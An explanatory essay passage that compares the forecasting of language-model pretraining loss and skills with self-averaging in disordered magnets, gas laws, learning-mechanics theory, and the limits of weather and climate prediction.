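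The blocks must be wider than the correlation length, the distance over which the states of atoms are linked. Suppose a cube of material is 1,000 atoms wide and the correlation length is 10 atoms. The cube contains a million nearly independent blocks, and if X varies by about 100% from block to block, it varies by only about 0.1% from cube to cube. If the correlation length is 500 atoms, the same billion atoms form only eight blocks, and X varies by about 35% from cube to cube. The number of blocks corresponds to the effective number of tokens or skills for the loss.

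The correlation length grows near a critical point, the temperature at which a material changes continuously from one phase to another. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism at its critical point of about 770 °C. At the critical point, correlations span the whole sample, so no independent blocks are left and Brout's argument no longer works.

Wiseman and Domany simulated magnets on square grids of up to 256 sites on a side, with each link between neighbouring sites randomly either strong or weak. Far from the critical temperature, the relative variance between samples fell in inverse proportion to the number of sites, as it would for independent parts. At the critical temperature, the relative variance of the magnetization didn't appear to fall toward zero. The energy still averaged out, but more slowly than it would with independent parts. So large samples of the same material at the same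 temperature had nearly the same energy, but their magnetization varied, even though both quantities are aggregates.

Aharony and Harris (1996), in *Absence of Self-Averaging and Universal Fluctuations in Random Systems Near Critical Points*, then worked out the theory and recovered Brout's result for samples much larger than the correlation length. For samples much smaller than the correlation length, they found that R falls slowly with size or not at all, depending on whether the disorder changes how the material behaves at its critical point.

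Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling*, tested both cases. In a two-dimensional magnet where disorder did not change the critical behaviour, the theory and their measurements imply that a sample ten times as wide has a relative variance about 70% lower, compared with 99% lower if its parts were independent. In a three-dimensional magnet with some of its atoms missing, the relative variance approached a constant as the samples got larger. Their own 1995 theory had predicted that it would shrink, and they concluded that Aharony and Harris were right. To learn the typical value for such a material, a physicist has to measure many samples, even if each one is very large.

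Each sample also had its own critical temperature. How strongly the samples responded to a magnetic field varied about 70 times less when each was measured at its own critical temperature than when all were measured at the same temperature. Most of the variation therefore came from differences in the temperature at which the change happened.

Something similar may be true of neural networks. Zhao and colleagues found that at certain sizes, some networks had learned addition while others, differing only in the seed, had not. If each run acquires a skill at its own size or training time, runs that differ sharply at one size could still go through much the same change. The comparison with magnets only suggests this possibility and is not evidence for it.

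They do show that one aggregate, such as the loss, can be almost identical across runs while another, such as the score on a narrow test, differs. A developer who trains a model once is relying on its loss to be self-averaging. The runs by van der Wal and colleagues support this for small models, but a developer can't cheaply repeat the largest runs to check. Self-averaging can also fail at more than one temperature. Spin glasses are magnets whose random interactions pull their atoms in conflicting directions, and according to *Rugged free-energy landscapes in disordered spin systems* (2011), they don't self-average anywhere in their ordered phase.

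### Why large-scale laws can be simple

The parts of most complex systems interact constantly, yet their statistics can behave as if the parts were independent. The philosopher Michael Strevens tried to explain why in *Bigger than Chaos* (2003). Whether one rabbit survives the month depends on countless details, such as which way a fox happened to turn. But the rabbit's chance of surviving may depend only on large-scale facts, such as the numbers of foxes and rabbits. If this is true of every rabbit, and one rabbit's fate gives no further information about another's given those facts, the details cancel out and the population follows a simple law.

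Strevens argues that sensitivity to small details can produce this independence. A tiny change in the speed of a roulette wheel can change the result from red to black. But within any narrow range of speeds, about as many speeds lead to red as to black, so the chance of red is nearly the same whatever the croupier's habits. On his account, chases in a field and collisions in a gas scramble the details in a similar way.

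For a language model, the matching condition would be that the chance of having learned a skill depends only on large-scale facts, such as the model's size, the amount of training text and how often the text requires the skill, and not on which other skills the model has learned. The condition fails when tasks share a component, as in Minniti and colleagues' experiments on small networks. It probably holds better for unrelated skills, such as French verbs and chess openings, than for skills that build on one another.

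In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that scientists could start from those laws and work out everything that large systems do. He argued that new regularities appear at each scale and that scientists have to discover them at that scale. His examples include the ammonia molecule, a pyramid of four atoms that turns inside out tens of billions of times a second and so has no lasting orientation. A sugar molecule, with many more atoms, can also exist in two mirror-image forms, but it practically never switches between them.

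Anderson's argument gives some support to the hope of finding simple laws for the loss, since an aggregate can have laws of its own that nobody could have inferred from its parts. But it is also a reason for caution about extrapolation, because his larger systems do things that small ones don't do at all. Averaging alone would only make a larger system steadier. Wei and colleagues traced their idea of emergent abilities in language models back to his article.

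### Matching the parts

The usual comparison pairs the parts of a gas and a language model as follows.

| Gas | Language model |
|---|---|
| Molecules | Tokens of the test text, or skills |
| Pressure | Pretraining loss |
| Volume, temperature and number of molecules, which an experimenter sets | Number of parameters and amount of training text, which a developer sets |
| Gas law | Scaling law |

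Both tokens and skills correspond to molecules in this comparison. Averaging over tokens makes the measured loss precise, while averaging over skills helps make the loss curve smooth. The comparison is close for tokens, since a test on many documents averages over nearly independent parts. It is looser for skills, because nobody has a list of a language model's skills or knows how independently it learns them.

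Physicists who study neural networks often draw the comparison differently. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review of the physics approach, pairs the loss with energy and the values of the parameters with the microscopic state of a material. Training then resembles a material settling into a state of low energy. The randomness from training on small batches of text acts like heat, with an effective temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. A very large network corresponds to a very large volume of material, where fluctuations vanish.

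This version describes how one network learns, whereas the comparison with pressure describes how the losses of trained networks depend on size and data, so results from one don't automatically carry over to the other. For instance, a physicist could show that training settles into low-energy states without learning how the final loss depends on the number of parameters.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of neural networks resembling the theories of physics was already taking shape, and proposed calling it learning mechanics. Mechanics studies how forces move objects, and training moves a network's parameters step by step against the gradient, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest. Unlike physicists studying a new material, researchers know the exact rule for every step and can record every parameter. Simon and colleagues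 therefore think the main obstacle to such a theory is the complexity of the process.

Part of Simon and colleagues' evidence is that networks become simpler to describe as they become very large. Physicists derive the gas law for an infinite number of molecules and then apply it to real containers of gas. Similarly, theorists can study a network whose layers have infinitely many neurons, and describe the whole population of neurons without tracking each one. Many theorists assume that real networks roughly approximate these infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

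The infinite-width theory has been useful in practice. In an ordinary set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so the settings that suit a small model don't suit a large one. A rule derived from the theory keeps the best learning rate nearly constant across widths, so developers can tune a small model and transfer its settings to a large one. This also helps loss forecasts, since poor tuning can hide a scaling law in small experiments.

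Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't yet explain, among other things, why the loss falls as a power law. The theory behind the learning-rate rule describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain how well the rule works at realistic widths. They also caution that the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

Huang and Deng reach a similar conclusion about the physics approach as a whole. They describe a unified theory as incomplete, with separate methods that each give a partial explanation and unclear boundaries between them. The mechanism behind scaling laws is still under investigation, and they leave open whether neural networks share universal laws, as different materials do near critical points. They expect a hierarchy of theories, each valid in its own range, rather than a single theory of deep learning.

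### A law without a derivation

In 1662 Robert Boyle reported, from measurements, that the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Daniel Bernoulli sketched a derivation from moving particles in 1738, but the kinetic theory of gases won general acceptance only in the nineteenth century. The scaling law for pretraining loss is at the stage Boyle's law was at in 1662, since developers fit it to data and nobody can derive its constants.

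A fitted law can fail without warning outside the range of the data. Carbon dioxide at 20 °C roughly follows Boyle's law at low pressure. Someone who had measured it only up to 10 atmospheres would expect its volume at 100 atmospheres to be a hundredth of its volume at 1 atmosphere. But it turns to liquid at about 57 atmospheres, and at 100 its volume is only about a fifth of that prediction. The average over molecules is still just as reliable, but the law fails because the molecules attract one another, which hardly mattered when they were far apart. Physicists can include this attraction in kinetic theory and so estimate when Boyle's law will fail. Developers have no comparable theory for judging how far to trust a scaling law.

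Simon and colleagues reply that scientists have often found laws before they could explain them. Kepler, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and others found theirs as regularities in data. Engineers built steam engines before there was a theory of heat engines, and people got aeroplanes to fly by trial and error before aerodynamics was mature. Critics also say that decades of theory have produced little. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that many more researchers now work on it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

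Quantum chemistry is a closer precedent. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), which proposes a theory of neural networks, describes how chemists in the 1950s began fitting simplified models to data on some molecules and applying them to others. These models worked better than the first-principles methods of the time. Theorists later showed how to calculate the fitted constants from first principles, which explained why the models worked on new molecules.

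Those fitted laws survived, but the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, did not. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance was within about 2% of the next value in the series. Neptune, discovered in 1846, was about 22% closer to the Sun than the formula predicted. The formula had no accepted physical basis. Loss forecasts have succeeded more often than the Titius–Bode law did, and developers can test them repeatedly, but the history of physics gives reason both to hope for a derivation and to keep checking the forecasts.

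### Training is not equilibrium

The probability law for a gas applies once the gas has settled into equilibrium, where every change from one microscopic state to another happens as often as the reverse change. Physicists call this condition detailed balance. Huang and Deng explain that training can break it, because the random error from small batches is stronger in some directions than in others and varies with the values of the parameters. The parameters can therefore keep circulating even after the loss has stopped changing. A pretraining run for a large model may not reach even that stage, since developers usually stop when they have used up their text or compute.

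If the noise were the same everywhere and in every direction, the standard law of statistical mechanics would give the probability that training ends in any given state, with lower-loss states more likely. Researchers could in principle use it to calculate how likely a finished network is to have a certain skill. Without such a law, they have to train many networks and count how many have the skill, as Zhao and colleagues did for addition.

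But this objection does less damage to the averaging argument, because the law of large numbers doesn't require equilibrium. A river is far from equilibrium, yet engineers can predict its steady flow without following the water molecules. Huang and Deng describe methods that track averages over neurons throughout training, and Simon and colleagues list fluid mechanics among their models for a science of learning. They point out that a single number, calculated from a pipe's width and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, helps to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, even though nobody can calculate the turbulent motion in detail. An equivalent number for neural networks might indicate when a group of skills is about to appear, but none is in general use.

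### Unequal skills

In a sample of 10^22 identical molecules, each molecule accounts for a negligible share of the pressure. Skills contribute much less equally to the loss. In the quantization model with a = 0.5, once a network has learned 10,000 skills, the effective number still to learn is about 80,000. This is enough for a smooth curve, but it is about 10^17 times smaller than the number of molecules, and early in training it is much smaller still. A single mechanism, the induction head, can leave a visible bump in the loss.

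Skills can also depend on a shared component, and groups that do resemble correlated blocks in a magnet. If most of the remaining skills depended on one mechanism, the model would be like a magnet at its critical point, where the correlated block is as large as the system. The loss would then change abruptly however many skills there were. Smooth loss curves at the model sizes developers have studied don't rule out such a point at larger sizes, just as measurements of iron far above 770 °C don't show where it becomes magnetic.

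The comparison with gas pressure is therefore too reassuring. A disordered magnet is a better comparison, because its properties are known to average well in some conditions and badly in others.

### Typical cases and worst cases

Martin and Hinrichs contrast two traditions in the theory of neural networks. Statistical learning theory seeks worst-case guarantees, which they say have often been uninformative for real networks or even the opposite of what happened. Statistical mechanics describes typical behaviour, which is usually closer to what people observe, although they criticise it for offering only qualitative analogies for large modern networks. Simon and colleagues also prioritise accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

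A theory of the typical case is enough for a gas because its rare states can be ignored in practice. The chance that 100 independent molecules will all be in the left half of a box is about 1 in 10^30, and with 10^22 molecules it is far smaller. Rare failures matter more for language models, because a widely used model gives so many responses that even very rare failures occur. People also search for inputs that cause failures, which has no equivalent in a gas. Forecasts of rare failures need other tools, such as the extreme-value method that Jones and colleagues used.

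The two cases also differ in what people want to know. An engineer designing a tyre needs to know the pressure, not the path of one molecule. A developer cares about the loss mainly as a sign of something else, and may urgently need to know about a single skill, such as whether the model can find security flaws in software. Even a perfect theory of the loss could fail to predict that skill, because one skill can improve greatly without visibly changing the average.

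Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They answer critics who care about a model's high-level behaviour by dividing the subject into levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the components inside a trained network and what each one does, is the biology. The psychology covers capabilities, personality and goals, and is the level farthest from the one where they expect simple laws. They hope that a rigorous theory of training will help researchers at the other levels by precisely defining ideas such as a feature or a circuit. If it does, it could help developers recognize the parts of a network behind a particular skill, though that is different from forecasting when a larger model will acquire the skill.

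## The comparison with weather and climate

Anyone can predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January, but no forecaster can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Climate scientists also forecast how much warmer the whole Earth will be decades from now. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues compared a language model's performance on one task to daily weather and its overall performance to a seasonal average.

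This version of the comparison relies only on averaging. A forecast of global warming also relies on the conservation of energy, and developers have no equally firm law for predicting pretraining loss.

### Why weather forecasts fail after about two weeks

A weather forecaster measures the current state of the atmosphere and uses a computer model of its physics to calculate what comes next. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that two slightly different starting states can develop into very different ones even if the equations contain no randomness. Instruments never measure the atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts with an error that grows.

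*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) reported that computer models suggested small errors in a weather forecast double every two to four days. A temperature error of 0.25 °C that doubled every three days would reach 1 °C after six days and 4 °C after twelve. The growth then slows, and eventually the forecast is no better than a realistic weather state picked at random.

In 1969 Lorenz argued that more accurate measurements can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because errors in single clouds grow faster than errors in large storms, errors in small eddies grow faster still, and all of them spread to larger scales. If errors at every scale instead doubled every three days, each halving of the starting error would add three days to the forecast, and a thousandfold improvement, about ten halvings, would add a month.

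Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, works out the consequence for a forecaster who has perfect measurements and a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes. Suppose the model can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes one source of error but leaves the errors inside the smaller boxes, and if those grow twice as fast, the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days. The total can never exceed

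7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Earlier in the 1960s, researchers had estimated a two-week limit on weather forecasts, using a model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's argument implied that better instruments and computers could not extend such a limit indefinitely.

*Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (2019) explains that Lorenz's derivation was flawed because it treated the atmosphere as a two-dimensional flow but gave it the energy pattern of a three-dimensional one. In a two-dimensional flow, errors grow at the same rate on every scale and the limit disappears. Rotunno and Snyder raised this objection in 2008 in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*. However, measurements show that at scales below about 1,000 km the atmosphere roughly has the energy pattern Lorenz assumed, so the limit still holds.

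More detailed simulations support this. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe how tiny errors scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, spread outwards, and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. This process matters little today because forecasts start with much larger errors. It would become the main limit only if forecasters cut those starting errors to about a tenth of their present size, so they can still forecast some days further ahead by measuring the starting conditions more accurately.

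### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate forecast. The first is a forecast from initial conditions, such as whether the next winter or the next century will be colder than this one, and it depends on the current state of the atmosphere and oceans. The second predicts how the climate would respond to a change in outside conditions, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It doesn't involve the order in which particular days of weather occur.

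Initial conditions still limit how far ahead averages can be forecast. Lorenz explained that any series without exact cycles eventually becomes unpredictable, and that averaging can't create exact cycles. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten. Averaging helps the forecaster only if something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, carries information forward.

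A scaling law is more like a climate forecast than a weather forecast. A developer can use it to estimate how the final loss would differ with 300 times the compute, without following the parameters through every training step. In both climate and loss forecasting, the forecaster needs to know how the average responds when somebody changes the conditions.

### How energy balance fixes the average

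The Earth absorbs sunlight and sends the same amount of energy back to space as heat. Carbon dioxide traps some of the outgoing heat. The resulting surplus, measured in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, is the radiative forcing. The Earth then warms, and a warmer planet gives off more heat, which gradually closes the gap. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, discuss a very simple climate model built on these quantities, which can be written as:

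T = (F − Q)/L

Here T is the warming, F is the forcing, Q is the heat still flowing into the oceans, and L is the extra heat that the Earth loses for each degree of warming.

In its latest full assessment, published in 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at about 3.9 watts per square metre and L at about 1.16 watts per square metre per degree. Once the oceans stop taking up heat, Q is zero and the warming is 3.9/1.16, or about 3.4 °C. The IPCC also weighed evidence from past climates and from the warming so far, and settled on a best estimate of 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

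The oceans delay much of this warming. If carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, it doubles in about 70 years, and the IPCC's best estimate of the warming at that point is 1.8 °C. By the formula, the oceans would then be absorbing 3.9 − 1.16 × 1.8, or about 1.8 watts per square metre, nearly half of the forcing.

This estimate doesn't average over weather. Storms and winds move heat around but can't create it, so the planet as a whole has to warm until its energy budget balances. Averaging matters less, but it keeps the temperature in any one year close to the calculated value. In the climate models that Hawkins and Sutton used, the global average for a single year typically differs from its trend by about 0.12 °C. The average for a decade differs by about 0.05 °C, a little more than the 0.04 °C expected if the ten years were independent, because warm years tend to cluster.

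These fluctuations are small compared with the IPCC's likely range, which is 1.5 °C wide. That range reflects uncertainty about how the planet will respond, especially its clouds, and would be just as wide if the temperature never fluctuated. Similarly, developers can measure the loss to within a thousandth of a nat without knowing the lowest value it can reach.

### Where the uncertainty in climate forecasts comes from

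Hawkins and Sutton separated the sources of uncertainty using 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each simulation and used the deviations from it to measure internal variability, the climate's natural fluctuation. They measured model uncertainty from the differences between the models' curves, and scenario uncertainty from the differences between the scenarios' averages.

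For forecasts of the next decade, internal variability made up 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. For the fourth decade ahead, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth decade, the choice of scenario was the largest source over much of the globe, although differences between models still contributed more near the poles. Internal variability also made up a larger share of the uncertainty in smaller regions.

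Weather forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look, but climate forecasts can improve for several decades. Internal variability stays about the same size as the warming grows, so the uncertainty shrinks relative to the expected change. This relative uncertainty was smallest about 40 years ahead for the globe and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles, and then grew as the emissions scenarios diverged.

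A larger area doesn't always give a clearer forecast. Forecasts for Africa were more certain, relative to the expected warming, than forecasts for the whole globe, because tropical temperatures fluctuate little and model projections differ less there.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the analysis with two newer generations of climate models. The table gives the shares of uncertainty in local temperature, averaged over the globe. The shares for internal variability are the remainder after subtracting the other two.

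| Decade | Generation | Internal variability | Models | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | Older | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| 2015–2024 | Newer | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | Older | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| 2045–2054 | Newer | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | Older | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| 2085–2094 | Newer | 1% | 45% | 54% |

In both generations of climate models, internal variability matters less over time, but the remaining uncertainty is split very differently between models and scenarios. The newer models disagree more about how strongly the Earth responds to greenhouse gases, and their scenarios diverge after 2014 rather than 2005.

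Lehner and colleagues also checked the smooth-curve method. They took many simulations from one model and treated each as if it came from a different model, so that the true model uncertainty was zero. For global temperature, the method attributed up to about 10% of the total uncertainty to differences between models, on average across the seven models tested. For the British Isles, the figure reached 50% with some of the models. The method had counted slow natural swings as part of the response to greenhouse gases. A developer who trains one network per size could make the same mistake by treating the result of a lucky seed as part of a task's trend.

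### Forty simulations of one future

Scientists can measure internal variability directly by running one climate model many times. In a 2012 experiment, they ran a model 40 times from 2000 to 2060, with carbon dioxide rising from about 380 to 570 parts per million in every run. The oceans, land and sea ice started in the same state each time. Only the atmosphere differed, starting from the weather of different days in December 1999 and January 2000.

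The table shows how much winters warmed between 2005 and 2060 in the runs with the least and the most warming in each place.

| Area | Least warming | Most warming |
|---|---|---|
| All land | 2.1 °C | 2.5 °C |
| United States without Alaska and Hawaii | 0.8 °C | 3.4 °C |
| Seattle | −0.1 °C | 4.1 °C |
| Phoenix | 0.9 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Mazatlán, Mexico | 1.0 °C | 2.5 °C |

The 40 runs gave nearly the same warming for the world's land as a whole, but in one of them Seattle's winters cooled slightly over 55 years, while in another they warmed by about 4 °C. The differences came from slow, chaotic shifts in large-scale winds. When the United States warmed more than usual, areas such as Canada, China and parts of the tropical Pacific warmed less, which cancelled much of the difference in the global average.

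Averaging over the United States helped less. The range for the whole country was wider than for Phoenix or Mazatlán, because the same wind patterns affect much of the country at once, so its many weather stations share much of their variation.

Rainfall was even harder to forecast. Winter precipitation over all land rose by 6% to 8%, but the change in places such as Seattle, and even over the southern half of North America, ranged from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 17%.

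These results came from one model, which exaggerated natural swings by 15% to 25% in some parts of North America, but the finding has held up in other models. Deser, Lehner and colleagues, in *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, gathered repeated simulations from seven models and concluded that better modelling cannot remove the limits that internal variability puts on accuracy, especially for single regions and decades. Lehner and colleagues found that internal variability would still account for more than 70% of the uncertainty about winter precipitation near Seattle at the end of the century. But the seven models differ widely in how much their climates fluctuate, and for global temperature at the start of the century, the share of uncertainty due to internal variability varies by almost 50 percentage points between them.

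### Applying the comparison to language models

Ganguli and colleagues mentioned the weather only in passing. A fuller version pairs the parts as follows.

| Climate | Language model |
|---|---|
| Global average temperature | Pretraining loss |
| Climate of one region | Task score |
| Weather on one day | One output |
| Carbon dioxide | Parameters, training text and compute |
| Emissions scenario | Future training recipe |
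| Internal variability | Differences between seeds |

The first two rows fit well. Climate scientists often express other quantities as a function of global temperature, much as developers convert a forecast of the loss into a task score, and this works better for some quantities than others. Lehner and colleagues found that global precipitation rises roughly in a straight line with global temperature. When they plotted precipitation against global temperature, projections from the newer and older models were equally uncertain, even though the models differed in how fast they projected the world would warm. For temperatures in the British Isles, the newer models' projections remained slightly more uncertain.

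Climate forecasts have a basis in physics that scaling laws lack, which weakens the comparison. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide in 1896, long before anyone could detect the effect in temperature records. Nobody derived the exponent of a scaling law before training networks to measure it, and no principle like the conservation of energy keeps the loss near the fitted curve.

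Climate models contain fitted parts too, so the contrast isn't absolute. Clouds are smaller than the grid boxes in most of these models, so scientists represent them with approximate formulas. Lorenz warned in 1975 that such a formula may fit the available data well but fail outside its range. Some models of the time used the Earth's temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects. The measurements behind that relation all came from the present warm period, and Lorenz doubted that it would hold in an ice age.

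Several AI systems now learn to forecast the weather from past records, so fitting can be compared directly with physics. Palmer notes that these systems are about as skilful as physics-based models. Selz and Craig tested six of them, including one that combines a neural network with a conventional fluid model, on starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. None reproduced the physical growth of such tiny errors. Some showed no rapid growth at all, as if the weather were predictable indefinitely. In others the errors grew quickly only because of numerical noise, and for some systems the result depended on the type of processor. Selz and Craig think the training data is probably the cause. Fitted systems can therefore be accurate on ordinary cases and wrong about a kind of case that their data didn't cover, which is also the main risk in extending a scaling law.

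### Scenarios, recipes and repeated runs

Lehner and colleagues stress that emissions scenarios are "what-if" cases without probabilities, so the average of several scenarios is not a best estimate of the future. An outsider who forecasts AI progress has the same problem with training recipes, because nobody can reliably assign a probability to a new way of preparing text or a new form of post-training.

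A developer forecasting its own next run is better placed than a climate forecaster, because it can decide to keep the recipe fixed, while no single government can control the world's emissions. But a change of recipe can alter the loss of the next model, whereas the climate responds slowly to changes in emissions. In Hawkins and Sutton's data, three very different emissions scenarios therefore gave nearly the same global temperature for the first 25 years.

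The comparison also fails for single outputs. A forecaster can't rerun next Tuesday's weather or measure today's atmosphere exactly. A developer has every parameter of a finished model and can run it on the same prompt as often as necessary to measure any uncertainty about its answers. Before training, the developer also knows the starting weights and the order of the text exactly. The final model is still hard to predict, mainly because there is usually no way to find out what training produces with less computation than the training itself.

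Task scores also differ from regional climate. The 40 simulated futures of Seattle varied widely, but in the runs by van der Wal and colleagues, models that differed only in their seeds mostly got similar test scores. For such tasks, the uncertainty in a forecast resembles model uncertainty, which better methods can reduce. Zhao and colleagues' addition networks are more like the Seattle simulations, since networks of the same size succeeded with some seeds and failed with others.

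Developers could use Hawkins and Sutton's accounting to find which source contributes most to their forecast uncertainty. Suppose that repeated small runs show a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, that forecasts from several plausible formulas have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that plausible changes of recipe contribute a standard deviation of 6 points. If the sources are independent, their variances are 4, 25 and 36, totalling 65. Seeds then account for about 6% of the uncertainty, formulas for 38% and recipes for 55%. Training more copies of each model would barely reduce the total, so this developer would do better to test formulas on larger models or settle the recipe early.

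### Tipping elements

Some large parts of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly once conditions pass a threshold, much as some model abilities appear suddenly. Scientists call these parts "tipping elements", and they include the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. Near the end of the last ice age, Greenland warmed by roughly 10 °C within decades, while the global average changed far less.

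In 1975 Lorenz called a system almost intransitive if it can stay in one set of typical conditions for a long time and then move to another without any obvious outside cause. He mentioned a conjecture that ice ages and warm periods are two such sets of conditions. If so, a long and steady record from one would give little warning of the other.

Tipping elements, such as ice sheets, show why a smooth global average is weak evidence about a region. Scientists can use the Earth's energy balance to estimate the warming by a certain date, but not the temperature at which an ice sheet starts to retreat irreversibly. They have to estimate that threshold separately, from the physics of ice and traces of earlier changes. Developers who can forecast the loss likewise need other evidence to find the loss at which a skill will appear, but they have no past evidence from models larger than the ones they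 have trained.

A large enough tipping element can also change the average. If a large area of ice melted, it would expose darker ground or water, which absorbs more sunlight and adds to global warming. In small language models, the induction head similarly affects the average loss.

### Damage at the extremes

Heatwaves, floods and droughts harm people more directly than the global average temperature does, and a modest change in the average can hide a large change in these extremes. If a city's daily summer temperatures follow a bell curve and a dangerously hot day occurs once in 1,000 days, raising the average by one standard deviation makes such days about 18 times as common. If the standard deviation instead grows by 20%, they become about five times as common even though the average stays the same.

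Climate models project the second case for southern Europe. In all seven models that Lehner and colleagues used, summers there get warmer and their temperatures also vary more from year to year.

Climate scientists can use physics to connect the average to the extremes. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, for example, which helps them estimate how much heavier the heaviest rain will become. Developers have no comparable relation between the loss and the rate of harmful outputs, and Jones and colleagues' extreme-value method can't supply one, because it needs a finished model.
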